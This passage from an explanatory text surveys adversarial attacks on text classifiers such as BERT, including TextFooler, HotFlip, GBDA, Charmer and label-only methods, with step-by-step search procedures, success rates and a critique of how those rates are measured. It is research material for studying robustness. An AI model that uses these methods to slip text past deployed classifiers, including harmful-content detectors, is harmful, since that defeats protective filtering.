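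The encoder's scores can also disagree with human judgments. Garg and Ramakrishnan tested one version of BAE that only replaced words and another that also inserted them. The encoder gave higher average scores to the version with insertions, but human annotators found its texts less natural. They also assigned those texts the original sentiment less often, 79–84% of the time on three datasets, compared with 84–85% for replacement alone.

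A language-model filter tests whether the altered text is probable English. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of n words is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the language model gave to word i after reading the words before it. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. This filter removes many clumsy substitutions, but "an excellent film" is about as predictable as "an awful film", so it does little to protect the meaning.

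The stricter version of TextFooler from the previous section uses LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker that looks for specific errors. Chiang and Lee found that LanguageTool missed most wrong verb forms. A grammar filter also makes little sense when the original texts are often ungrammatical. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) give tweets and forum posts as examples in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*.

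The last common filter is a cap on the share of words changed. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, note that most attacks have no such cap and sometimes change every word in a sentence. For their comparison of defences, they allowed changes to 30% of the words in AG News and 10% in IMDB, or about 13 and 21 words in texts of average length. They chose these limits based on how the target model's accuracy under attack changed as the limits rose, so the limits are weak evidence of how many changes readers will tolerate. Percentage caps are also awkward for short texts. In the seven-word toy review, a 10% cap allows no changes, a 20% cap allows one and a 30% cap allows two.

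Even several filters together leave many bad substitutions. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) combined human ratings of individual substitutions with a probability calculation and concluded that 96–99% of the attacks they analysed, from four word-swapping methods, had failed to preserve the meaning. Such a figure can be this high partly because errors accumulate. If each substitution independently had an 80% chance of being acceptable, all ten substitutions in a text would be acceptable only 11% of the time.

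Jin and colleagues' evaluation of TextFooler was far more favourable. Their judges compared altered film-review snippets with the originals, scoring each pair 1 for similar, 0.5 for ambiguous and 0 for dissimilar, and the average was 0.91. Judging a whole text on such a coarse scale is more lenient than judging every substitution. But Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers also judged whole texts and found that the meaning had often changed, so the more critical evaluation seems closer to the truth. That evaluation concerns meaning, though, and an altered review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably positive or negative.

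### What grammar forbids in a one-word swap

In a one-word swap, the new word has to fit grammatically with all the words around it. TextFooler's errors show several ways this fails.

Subjects and verbs must agree. In the phrase about computer animation, TextFooler also changed "faces" to "face", producing "their computer animated face are very affective". This change passed the part-of-speech filter because both words are nouns.

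A replacement verb must have the right form and fit the object already in the sentence. TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other". Changing "testify" to "testifies" would correct the form, but the verb still could not take "the ransom money" as its object.

Some of these errors are easy to prevent. Zang and colleagues reduce each word to its base form, look up replacements, and then add the original ending to the replacement. In Roth and colleagues' example of this procedure, "cats" and "sleeping" become "felines" and "resting". The procedure also enlarges the candidate set, because the program can find replacements for "cats" under "cat".

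Restoring an ending can't help when a different word needs correcting. In the toy review, replacing "dull" with "uninspired" requires changing "a" to "an". To protect grammar, TextFooler never alters stop words, which are very common words such as "a" and "the". This rule usually works, but here it prevents the correction even if the cap allows two changes.

The following table applies the filters to five possible replacements for "dull". "Great" and "dullness" are not in the toy model's vocabulary, so their weights are 0. All five would change the label to positive.

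| Replacement | New score | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| dullness | +1.1 | fails the part-of-speech filter |
| great | +1.1 | grammatical, but reverses the meaning |
| uninspired | +1.0 | needs "an" in place of "a" |
| slow | +0.6 | grammatical, but changes the meaning |
| tedious | +0.2 | passes |

"Slow" is the hardest of these to filter out automatically. A thesaurus may well list it as a synonym of "dull", and it fits the sentence, but it describes the film's pace, and some people like slow films. A dictionary check for antonyms should reject "great", but only if the dictionary pairs it with "dull". "Tedious", the only valid replacement, changes the score least. If the starting score were slightly lower, say −0.8 instead of −0.5, "tedious" would no longer change the label, but "great" and "dullness" still would.

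### Rewriting whole sentences

An attack that rewrites the whole sentence can adjust the grammar too. For example, "Apart from one funny scene, the film is uninspired" needs no "an", and the toy model scores it +1.0. Part-of-speech filters and caps on changed words help little here, because the new sentence need not match the old one word for word. Whether the meaning is preserved then depends on the quality of the paraphrase and on any similarity test that follows.

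*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer and colleagues, 2018) uses a neural network that takes a sentence and a target sentence structure, and writes a paraphrase with that structure. The attacker can request several structures and test whether any of the paraphrases fool the target model. Changing only the structure would not fool the toy model, which ignores word order, but it can affect BERT.

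Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) look for replacement rules that work on many texts. A rule might change "What" to "Which" before a noun. They start from paraphrases made by translating sentences into another language and back, extract replacement patterns that change the target model's answers, and keep only those that preserve meaning and apply widely. Jin and colleagues report that human raters preferred the adversarial examples from these rules to ones written by people. Rules also reduce the work of human checking, because someone can reject a bad rule before it affects hundreds of texts.

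More recent attacks use stronger language models. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) attack sentiment models for Bangla, which has few of the dictionaries that attacks on English text rely on. One of their attacks paraphrases a text with a model trained to paraphrase, and another translates it into English and back. They require the original and new texts to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, measured with a multilingual sentence encoder.

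The paraphrase and translation attacks were less effective than word substitution. BAE had the highest attack success rate in the study, 54.2%. One likely reason is that the other attacks produce a single new version of each text and test whether it changes the label, while BAE keeps trying different words. The similarity threshold is an automatic measure with the weaknesses described above, so we can't use it to determine how many paraphrases a reader would accept. In Pfründer and colleagues' study, human raters judged the stories that Llama 3.3 rewrote, and the results favoured the attacker, but the raters compared each story only with a short summary of the original.

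### Changing characters instead of words

Character attacks misspell a word and rely on the reader to recognise it, so they don't need a set of candidate synonyms. In the toy review, inserting one letter to change "dull" to "dulll" raises the score to +1.1 because the new word isn't in the model's vocabulary. BERT has no unknown words in this sense, but it may split a misspelt word into different pieces and so compute different embeddings.

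*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a character-level attack called Charmer. Its main constraint is a limit on the Levenshtein distance from the original text, usually ten. At each step Charmer finds the positions where a change has the most effect, tries every allowed character there, and keeps the best edit. It can insert, delete or replace characters, including spaces.

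On SST-2, Charmer changed BERT's label for every text that BERT had classified correctly, with an average of 1.5 character edits. TextFooler succeeded on 95% of these texts and needed 17 edits, because replacing a word changes most of its letters. Against Llama 2, an older chat model prompted to act as a classifier, a faster version of Charmer succeeded on 95% of the texts and TextFooler on 86%.

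Abad Rocamora and colleagues regard a small edit distance as a way to preserve meaning. This is reasonable for obvious typos, and it agrees with the finding from *Adversarial GLUE* that annotators had less trouble with misspellings than with synonyms. But changing one character can also produce a different word. "A full film" and "a dulll film" are both one edit away from "a dull film", but a reader who sees "full" has no reason to suspect that the writer meant "dull". The researchers accept that an edit may destroy the meaning of a single word as long as the sentence keeps its meaning, but a small edit distance can't guarantee that it does.

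One defence is to run a spelling corrector on text before it reaches the target model. Earlier studies found such defences effective, but only against attacks that could not change a word's first or last letter, change the same word twice, change words of fewer than four letters, or use anything except lowercase English letters. Under these rules, Charmer succeeded on 70% of texts against a spelling corrector and on 1% against a defence that gives similarly spelt words the same representation. Without the rules, it succeeded on 100% against both. Dropping just the lowercase rule raised its success rate against the second defence from 1% to 98%.

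Training on altered texts gave more lasting protection, but only against the type of edit used in training. After training on Charmer's examples, BERT changed its label for 20% of texts under a one-character attack, down from 64%, but TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms, still succeeded on 95%. Training on examples from TextGrad, another word-swapping attack, reduced TextFooler's success to 71% but left BERT no better at handling character edits.

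## How attacks search for an edit that changes the label

Candidate lists and filters determine which altered texts an attack may use. There are usually far too many of these texts to try them all, so the attack has to search for one that the target model mislabels.

### Counting the possible edits

Suppose a text has 20 words and each word has 10 permitted replacements. Counting the original word, each position has 11 options, so there are 11²⁰ possible texts, or about 7 × 10²⁰. A target model that labelled a million texts a second would need 21 million years to label them all. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in general, W words with T replacements each yield (T + 1)ᵂ − 1 altered texts, where subtracting 1 excludes the original.

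A limit on the number of changes makes the problem much smaller. With at most two changes, the 20-word text has

1 + (20 × 10) + (190 × 100) = 19,201

versions, including the original, since there are 190 ways to choose two words out of 20. An attacker with a generous query budget can test them all. Allowing a third change raises the total to about 1.2 million. For a 215-word text, roughly the average length of an IMDB review, even two changes give 2.3 million versions.

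The number of candidate replacements also depends on their source. Zang and colleagues found about three replacements per word on SST-2 with WordNet and about 11 with HowNet.

The toy sentiment model adds up its word weights, so the attacker can test each replacement on its own and combine the best ones. In BERT, the effect of one replacement depends on the other words, including other replacements. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proves that finding the best set of changes is NP-hard for classifiers in general, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Attacks therefore use shortcuts that often find a good edit but may miss one that exists.

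### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler needs score access. Jin and colleagues designed it to find the words that matter most to the target model and to change those first:

1. Send the original text and record the probability of its label.
2. Delete each word in turn, send the shortened text, and calculate the word's importance from the change in the probabilities.
3. Sort the words by importance and drop the stop words.
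4. Take the most important remaining word, list its near-synonyms, and discard those that fail the part-of-speech or sentence-similarity filter.
5. Send the text with each remaining candidate in place. If any of them change the label, return the one that keeps the text most similar to the original. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the probability of the original label most, if any of them lowers it, and repeat from step 4 with the next word.

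A word's importance is how much the original label's probability drops when the word is deleted. If the deletion changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability, which doubles the importance when there are only two labels. Deleting words from the toy review "a dull film with one funny scene" gives the following results.

| Deleted word | Score | Probability of "negative" | Importance |
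|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.5 | 0.62 | |
| dull | +1.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| a, with, one or scene | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0 |
| film | −0.6 | 0.65 | −0.02 |
| funny | −1.7 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

The attack tries to replace "dull" first. Suppose "tedious" is the only candidate that passes the filters. Substituting it raises the score to +0.2, a probability of 0.55 for "positive", so the label changes and the attack ends. It has used nine queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and one for "tedious". Checking the filters uses no queries because they run on the attacker's own computer.

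If the review had started at −0.8, "tedious" would not have been enough to change the label. TextFooler would have kept "tedious" and moved on to "scene", "film" and "funny". No replacement for any of them could have raised the score above 0, so the attack would have failed.

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 11.5%. It replaced 16.7% of the words and used 166 queries per text on average. IMDB reviews are about 11 times as long and took 1,134 queries. The number of queries grows roughly in line with text length because TextFooler deletes each word once and tries replacements for each word at most once.

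Jin and colleagues also tested how much the ranking contributes. When they chose words at random and changed the same share of them, BERT's accuracy on MR was still 68.3%. Yoo and colleagues found a much smaller effect. An attack that tried words in random order succeeded on 53.4% of MR reviews, compared with 54.0% for one that ranked them by deletion. This is probably because their random attack could keep changing words until it succeeded or ran out of words. If so, ranking affects how many words the attack changes more than whether it succeeds. On Yelp texts that every method attacked successfully, the random-order attack changed 11.2% of the words and the deletion-ranked attack changed 9.4%.

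### Wider searches

TextFooler chooses a replacement for one word before testing replacements for the next. Plain greedy search instead tests every candidate in every position in each round and keeps the single best change. For 20 words with 10 candidates each, this could take 2,101 queries, while TextFooler's method takes at most 221. Beam search keeps several of the best texts after each round and extends all of them, so a change that looks second-best at first can still be part of the final edit.

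The Genetic attack from the earlier comparisons comes from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018). It uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of texts by imitating natural selection. The attack starts by making 60 altered versions of the original, each with one word changed. To change a word, it picks one at random, favouring words with many near-synonyms. It finds up to eight neighbours of that word in the counter-fitted embeddings, keeps the four that a language model scores as most likely in context, and inserts the one that gives the wrong label the highest probability.

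That probability also serves as a text's fitness. If the fittest text has the wrong label, the search ends. Otherwise, the program copies the fittest text into the next generation and fills the other 59 places with children. To make each child, it draws two parents at random, favoring fitter texts, takes each word from one parent or the other, and then changes one more word. Crossing two parents can combine useful changes that arose separately.

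The search stops after 20 generations, which may take about 5,000 queries. Against an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word, it succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews while changing 14.7% of the words. In one negative review, it replaced "terrible" with "horrific" twice and "horrifying" once, and replaced two milder words, which changed the label to "positive". Repeatedly making the same kind of change to a single text succeeded on only 52% of reviews, but that method picked its words at random, so the result doesn't show that a genetic algorithm beats a greedy search that ranks words first.

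SememePSO, the HowNet-based attack of Zang and colleagues, uses particle swarm optimisation, and its "particles" are again 60 altered texts. The attack records the best version each text has reached and the best version overall. In every round, it may copy some words into a text from that text's own best version and some from the overall best. It favours each text's own best version early on, to explore different edits, and the overall best later, so that the texts converge. It also makes random substitutions to add variety, but these become less likely as a text moves away from the original and stop once half its words have changed.

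With the same WordNet candidates, swarm search succeeded against BERT on 80.9% of SST-2 texts, the genetic algorithm on 78.4% and a greedy method on 64.6%. Yoo and colleagues compared more methods, again giving each the same candidates and filters. The table shows their results for BERT with WordNet candidates, with query counts averaged over successful attacks.

| Search method | MR: success | MR: queries | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries |
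|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 53.4% | 24 | 53.9% | 118 |
| Deletion ranking, as in TextFooler | 54.0% | 40 | 54.3% | 238 |
| Greedy | 59.4% | 69 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam search, keeping 8 texts | 65.8% | 303 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic algorithm | 65.6% | 1,063 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 65.4% | 2,078 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

On the short MR reviews, beam search did as well as the two population methods with far fewer queries. On the longer Yelp reviews, swarm search found the most adversarial examples but used about 120 times as many queries as deletion ranking. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and word ranking for longer ones, unless the number of queries doesn't matter. Greedy and beam search changed the fewest words. On Yelp they changed fewer than 5%, about half as many as swarm search.

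The choice of candidate words affected the success rate more than the choice of search method. Greedy search against BERT on Yelp succeeded on 39.5% of texts when the candidates came from counter-fitted embeddings, 63.2% when they came from WordNet and 93.2% when they came from HowNet. The filters differed slightly, but the size of the gap suggests that a new attack may have a higher success rate simply because it has more words to choose from. Yoo and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including Jin and colleagues' comparison of TextFooler with the genetic attack, for changing the constraints and the search method at the same time.

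### Estimating the effect of a swap from the weights

An attacker who has the target model's weights can estimate the effect of a swap without running the model on the altered text. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, do this with the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that rises as the model becomes more wrong about a text, and its gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each number in the input increased slightly. If word a has embedding e_a and a possible replacement b has embedding e_b, then

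change in loss ≈ (e_b − e_a) · gradient,

where the gradient is the part that belongs to the embedding of word a. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Ebrahimi and colleagues write the formula in terms of lists that have a 1 for the chosen word or character and a 0 for every other one, which gives the same estimate.

The program runs the model forwards once to get the loss and backwards once to get the gradient, which is enough to estimate how each possible swap in the text would change the loss. With 20 word pieces and BERT's vocabulary of 30,000, there are about 600,000 possible swaps, and testing each one directly would take a separate query. To make several swaps, HotFlip recalculates the gradient after each one and uses beam search to choose a sequence of changes.

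For the toy model, the same kind of estimate is exact if the attacker applies it to the score. The gradient is the table of word weights, so changing "dull" to "tedious" raises the score by −0.9 − (−1.6) = 0.7. For a neural network, the estimate assumes that the loss keeps rising at the same rate from one embedding to the other. This works for small movements, but the embeddings of two synonyms can be far apart.

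Lei and colleagues attacked a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short runs of words, and allowed changes to 20% of the words in Yelp reviews. Choosing replacements by gradient alone succeeded on 9.1% of reviews, while greedy search using the model's actual scores succeeded on 45.0%. Their own method uses the gradient only to pick five promising words, then tests combinations of replacements for those words on the model itself. It succeeded on 55.9% and took about a quarter as long as greedy search. The comparison probably overstates its advantage somewhat, because their network switched off a random 5% of its units each time it ran. This made the scores fluctuate, and the effect of changing one word was harder to distinguish from the noise than the effect of changing five.

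HotFlip works best on characters. Against a news classifier that reads text character by character, it succeeded on more than 90% of articles, even when the classifier had to assign the wrong label a probability of at least 0.9. For a sentiment model that reads whole words, Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have an embedding similarity above 0.8 to the original word and the same part of speech, and they barred changes to stop words. With one or two swaps, they found only 41 adversarial examples on SST, 2% of the texts that the model had labelled correctly. In one, a reviewer calls "Enigma" a good name for an obtuse film, and changing "good" to "terrific" makes the model label the negative review positive.

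The figure is low more because the constraints are strict than because the attack lacked information about the model. But HotFlip relies on estimates, so it may have missed some examples. Testing every permitted pair of swaps would have shown how many there were, and this should have been feasible with so few permitted replacements.

### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

Greedy search can fail when changes reinforce each other. Suppose either adjective in "a dull, tedious film" is enough for a neural model to label the phrase negative. Replacing one adjective barely changes the score, while replacing both changes it a lot. Because the first replacement has little effect by itself, a greedy search may use its permitted changes on other words.

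Lei and colleagues identify conditions that rule this out. They define f(S) as the highest score for the wrong label that the attacker can reach by changing only words in the set S. Adding a word to S can never reduce f(S), because the attacker may leave that word alone. The function f is submodular if it also has diminishing returns, meaning that for any set X contained in a larger set Y, and any word w outside Y,

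f(X ∪ {w}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {w}) − f(Y).

In other words, being allowed to change one more word helps at least as much early in the attack as late. In the toy model it helps equally at any point, because each word contributes to the score independently of the rest. The example with two harsh adjectives violates this condition.

If f is submodular, a classic theorem guarantees that greedy search with a fixed limit on the number of changed words achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase in f. The attack can still fail. Suppose a review needs an increase of 0.5 to change its label and the best pair of changes gives 0.7. Greedy search is guaranteed an increase of only 0.44, so it could fail to change the label even though an adversarial example exists.

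Lei and colleagues prove that f is submodular for two simplified networks. One is a convolutional network without its final softmax layer, under three assumptions:

- The runs of words that it examines don't overlap.
- Its output weights are all zero or positive.
- The attacker considers only replacements that do not lower the response of any of its pattern detectors.

The other is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and keeps a single number as its memory. The weights on that number must be positive, and the function that updates it must never decrease and must flatten out as its input grows.

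Practical classifiers do not meet these conditions. Convolutional networks for text normally have overlapping windows and some negative weights, recurrent networks have hundreds of memory units, and BERT has a different structure. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can calculate f(S), which may require trying every combination of replacements for the words in S. Most greedy attacks avoid this search by never revisiting a word.

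Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on models like BERT "may be approximately submodular". Their results are consistent with this. Beam search can recover from a poor first choice, but it improved on greedy search by only about one to six percentage points against BERT on the review datasets. Both methods are imperfect, however, and comparing them doesn't show how many adversarial examples both missed.

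### GBDA: searching over probabilities instead of words

Attacks on images usually follow the gradient in many small steps, which is impossible with words because no word lies halfway between "dull" and "tedious". In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) instead search over word probabilities, which can change gradually. Their method, GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack), needs the target model's weights.

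GBDA gives each position in the text a list of numbers, one for every word piece in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns each list into probabilities, and drawing one piece at random for each position produces a complete text. The attack adjusts the numbers to make the drawn texts likely to be adversarial examples. At the start, every number is 0 except the one for the original piece, which is 12 or 15. With a vocabulary of 30,000, this gives the original piece a probability of about 84% or 99%, so the search begins close to the original text.

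Random drawing interrupts the gradient, because a tiny change in a probability usually leaves the drawn piece the same and occasionally replaces it with another. GBDA therefore uses a smooth substitute, the Gumbel-softmax. If θⱼ is the number for piece j, the program adds random noise gⱼ and calculates the share

πⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ)/T),

where the sum covers all pieces v in the vocabulary. The temperature T controls how close the result is to a choice of one piece. Suppose only "dull" and "tedious" are in play and their numbers plus noise come to 2.1 and 1.6. At T = 0.5, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27. At T = 0.1, they are 0.99 and 0.01, which is almost a definite choice of "dull".

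The program then feeds the target model a mixture of embeddings in these proportions. In the toy model, a mixture of 0.73 "dull" and 0.27 "tedious" contributes 0.73 × (−1.6) + 0.27 × (−0.9) = −1.41 to the score. No real word has this effect, but the contribution changes smoothly with the proportions, so the program can calculate which way to adjust θ.

GBDA adjusts the numbers to reduce the average, over random draws, of

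margin loss + λ₁ × improbability + λ₂ × (1 − similarity).

The margin loss is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label, plus a safety margin κ, or zero if that total is negative. With κ = 3, the toy review starts with a margin loss of 0.5 + 3 = 3.5, and changing "dull" to "tedious" reduces it only to 2.8. The loss reaches zero when "positive" leads by 3 points, which gives it a probability of 0.95. The margin is useful because the final texts are drawn at random, and some of them will give the wrong label a smaller lead than the average does.

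The improbability term comes from a language model and is high when the pieces don't form likely English. The similarity term is BERTScore, which uses embeddings that take context into account to match each piece of the original with the most similar piece in the altered text, and gives rare pieces more weight. Both terms penalize altered text that scores badly but don't rule it out.

After 100 rounds of adjustment, the program draws up to 100 texts from the final probabilities and sends them to the target model, stopping when the model mislabels one. Making an adversarial example takes about 20 seconds. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack for BERT and two related models, GPT-2 and XLM. GPT-2 is an early OpenAI language model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned as a classifier, and XLM is multilingual. The last column gives BERT's accuracy after a TextFooler attack.

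| Dataset | GPT-2 | XLM | BERT | BERT after TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.8% → 6.6% | 94.4% → 5.4% | 95.1% → 2.5% | 12.6% |
| Yelp | 97.8% → 2.9% | 96.3% → 3.4% | 97.3% → 4.7% | 6.6% |
| IMDB | 93.8% → 7.6% | 87.6% → 0.1% | 93.0% → 3.0% | 13.6% |

GBDA's texts also had a higher average sentence similarity to the originals than TextFooler's, for example 0.92 against 0.74 on Yelp. The gradient accounts for only part of GBDA's advantage, because GBDA can also use any piece in the vocabulary, while TextFooler must choose from a list of near-synonyms and match the part of speech.

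In one example, a news item reports that the European Commission is about to approve talks with Turkey on joining the European Union. GBDA changed "European Commission" to "eurozone Union" and the second "Turkey" to "Barcelona", and GPT-2's label switched from "world" to "business" with near-total confidence. The new text is fairly fluent but reports something different, and "eurozone" reasonably suggests a business story. In another item, GBDA changed "personal computers" to "personal consumers". Without the language-model term, GBDA produced garbled text, with fragments such as "accessrage negotiations".

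Because GBDA changes all positions together, it can turn "a" into "an" in the same step as it changes the next word, which is an advantage over swapping words one at a time. But it can't insert or delete pieces, so if a model's vocabulary splits "uninspired" into three pieces and keeps "dull" whole, one can't replace the other. The model might also split the finished text into different pieces from the ones GBDA drew. For example, the pieces "jui" and "cy" spell "juicy", which the model might split into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of pieces, and they measured accuracy after splitting the texts again. Texts drawn from the final probabilities can also fool models other than the one whose weights the attacker used.

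### Searching with labels only

None of these methods works if the target model returns only a label, because most deletions leave the label unchanged and the attacker can't rank the words. The attacker can instead start with a heavily altered text that the model already mislabels, then bring it back towards the original while checking that the label stays wrong. Lowd and Meek's label-only attack on spam filters also began by finding where the label flips.

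Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, describe their method as the first of this kind for neural text classifiers. It has three stages:

1. Replace randomly chosen words with random near-synonyms, one at a time, until the label changes. If 30% of the words have changed and the label has not, give up.
2. Put each original word back by itself and discard any restoration that brings back the correct label. Carry out the others in order, starting with the one that does most for similarity, and stop before the label returns to the correct one.
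3. Improve what remains with a genetic algorithm that replaces the substitutes with closer synonyms or with the original words.

In the toy review, the random stage might change "film" to "movie", which leaves the label negative, and then "dull" to "tedious", which gives a score of +0.1 and makes the label positive. Restoring "dull" would make the label negative again, but restoring "film" would not, so the attack restores "film" and ends with "a tedious film with one funny scene", the same text that TextFooler found. It used only five queries by luck. If it had changed "scene" and "funny" first, it would have reached the 30% limit and failed.

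The genetic algorithm that Alzantot and colleagues use starts with correctly labelled texts and selects those closest to being mislabelled. In the last stage of this attack, every text in the population is already mislabelled, and the genetic algorithm selects those most similar to the original. The attacker can measure similarity without querying the target, so a fine-grained score is available even though the target returns only labels. Checking the label of each new text still requires a query, so the last stage takes many of them.

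*SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the genetic algorithm with a simpler procedure. For each word that still differs from the original, it samples a few synonyms and picks one that keeps the label wrong as an anchor. It then tries only synonyms that are closer to the anchor than to the original word, on the assumption that they are likely to keep the label wrong too. Of those that do, it takes the one most similar to the original word. Against BERT on MR, it changed 10.6% of the words, compared with 13.3% for Maheshwary and colleagues' method. It also worked on commercial services from Google and Alibaba, where it changed about 8% and 6% of the words.

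These refinements don't change how often the attack succeeds. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, BERT's accuracy on MR fell from 85.0% to 1.0% with every method, because all the methods began with the same random substitutions. Once that stage produces a text that BERT mislabels, the attack has succeeded, and the later stages only make the text more like the original. The low accuracy therefore mostly reflects how freely the random stage may replace words. It isn't evidence that an attacker who sees only labels can do almost as well as one who sees scores under the same constraints.

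Later methods try to use fewer queries. One of them, LeapAttack, uses random samples to estimate where the boundary between the labels lies, then moves the altered text towards it, according to the review of earlier work in *SEP-Attack* (2026). *LBA* (2026) treats the search as sampling from a probability distribution and is tested on targets that include GPT-4o. *OASIS* (2026) optimises sequences of attackers.

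In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that starting from a heavily altered text wastes queries and produces worse texts. Their attack starts from the original and looks for a pivot set, a small group of words that tends to preserve the label when other words change. To test a group, the program keeps its words, hides a random selection of the others, and records how often the label stays the same. In the toy review, "dull" is a pivot set by itself because the score can't rise above −0.5 while it remains, whichever other words the program hides. In a real example from MR, "great" alone did not preserve the label, but "great" and "character" together did.

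Each test gives only a yes or no, so the program needs many of them to evaluate a group. It spends most of its queries on the groups that are hardest to distinguish from the best one, and stops when the evidence is strong enough or it has used its allotted queries. Then it replaces the pivot words with near-synonyms. Liang and colleagues report that, with a budget of 100 queries per text, the attack balances success and number of changed words better than seven earlier label-only attacks. The repeated tests serve the same purpose as TextFooler's deletions, since the share of unchanged labels roughly substitutes for the missing score.

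## What an attack success rate measures

Each search in the previous section succeeds or fails on a single text. Researchers summarise many such results in one of two figures. The attack success rate is the share of correctly labelled texts for which the attack finds an adversarial example. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the target model still labels correctly after the attack.

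### Converting one figure into the other

Texts that the model mislabels from the start lower its after-attack accuracy but don't enter the success rate. Therefore

after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

In Jin and colleagues' test of TextFooler on MR, a set of film-review snippets, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. Out of every 1,000 snippets, BERT labelled 860 correctly before the attack and 115 after it. The attack therefore succeeded on 745 of the 860, a success rate of 86.6%.

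Not every study uses these definitions. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the success rate as the share of crafted texts that the target model mislabels. Suppose an attack produces altered versions of only 40 out of 100 correctly labelled texts, and 36 of these versions fool the model. The success rate is 90% by this definition (36 of 40) and 36% by the usual one (36 of 100).

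Liang and colleagues define attack success rate as the proportion of examples successfully misclassified, which leaves unclear whether it includes examples the model got wrong before the attack. This matters when the model makes many such mistakes. Their attack had a 93.5% success rate against Qwen2.5, a small language model that they prompted to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics. Without the attack, the model labelled only 23.7% of the questions correctly. If the success rate includes the model's original mistakes, the attack succeeded on about 73% of the questions the model had originally got right.

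Some attacks produce several altered versions of each text. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines two rates. The sample-level rate counts a text as a success if any version fools the model, while the candidate-level rate counts every version separately. If an attack makes ten versions of each text and exactly one of them fools the model, the sample-level rate is 100% and the candidate-level rate is 10%.

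### Query budget and text length

A success rate also depends on how many times the attack may query the classifier. *LBA* reports TextFooler's success rate against BERT at three query budgets per dataset.

| Dataset | Average words | Queries allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 50 / 100 / 150 | 13.7% / 51.9% / 73.2% |
| AG News | 43 | 100 / 200 / 300 | 16.1% / 36.2% / 55.9% |
| Yelp | 152 | 200 / 400 / 600 | 32.2% / 63.0% / 80.1% |
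| IMDB | 215 | 400 / 700 / 1,000 | 40.3% / 66.0% / 75.0% |

With a budget of 50 queries, ranking the words in a 20-word snippet leaves TextFooler only 29 queries for testing replacements, and a single word can have up to 50 candidates. Ranking takes more queries on longer texts, so they look safer when the budget is fixed. With 400 queries, TextFooler succeeded on 63.0% of Yelp reviews but only 40.3% of the longer IMDB reviews.

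Once the query budget is large enough, length helps the attacker because a longer text has more words to change. Two studies tested LeapAttack, a label-only method, on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Liang and colleagues found that with 100 queries it succeeded on 25.9% of SST-2 texts and 7.6% of Yelp reviews, which are longer. *OASIS* reports 18.7% on SST-2 and 52.0% on Yelp with 1,000 queries. The studies also differed in other ways, which may explain the lower rate on SST-2, but the larger budget probably explains most of the sevenfold rise on Yelp.

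An equal query budget doesn't make success rates comparable if the attacks follow different rules. With 50 queries on MR, the label-only attacks in *LBA* succeeded on 90.7% of texts, while TextFooler, which had access to the classifier's scores, succeeded on 13.7%. The label-only attacks start from random substitutions, and at this budget they changed 14–31% of the words in a successful text, compared with 11% for TextFooler.

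Many of the extra successes were not valid. Ten volunteers labelled altered MR texts that the label-only attacks produced with 100 queries, and gave them the original label only 63–70% of the time. The success rate at this budget was 93.6%, so roughly 59–66% of texts both fooled BERT and kept their label for readers. The volunteers would have disagreed with some of the original labels even if the texts had not been altered. On IMDB, where a bad substitution is a smaller part of the text, the volunteers gave the original label 87–91% of the time for four of the five attacks and 64% for the other.

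### Matching the constraints to human judgement

Morris and colleagues measured how much of a published success rate remains when the constraints match people's judgement. They first examined the output of two attacks, TextFooler against BERT and Genetic against an LSTM. For each attack and dataset, they picked 100 successful examples at random and showed each one to ten online workers, with the original and altered texts side by side. The workers rated how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

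The researchers had proposed 4 as the minimum acceptable average, but TextFooler scored 3.28 and Genetic 2.70. The workers often disagreed, and on average only about five out of ten chose the most popular answer. The researchers avoided asking whether two texts were "similar" because people tend to say yes when the texts share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. Jin and colleagues had asked about similarity, which may have contributed to TextFooler's much better result in their evaluation.

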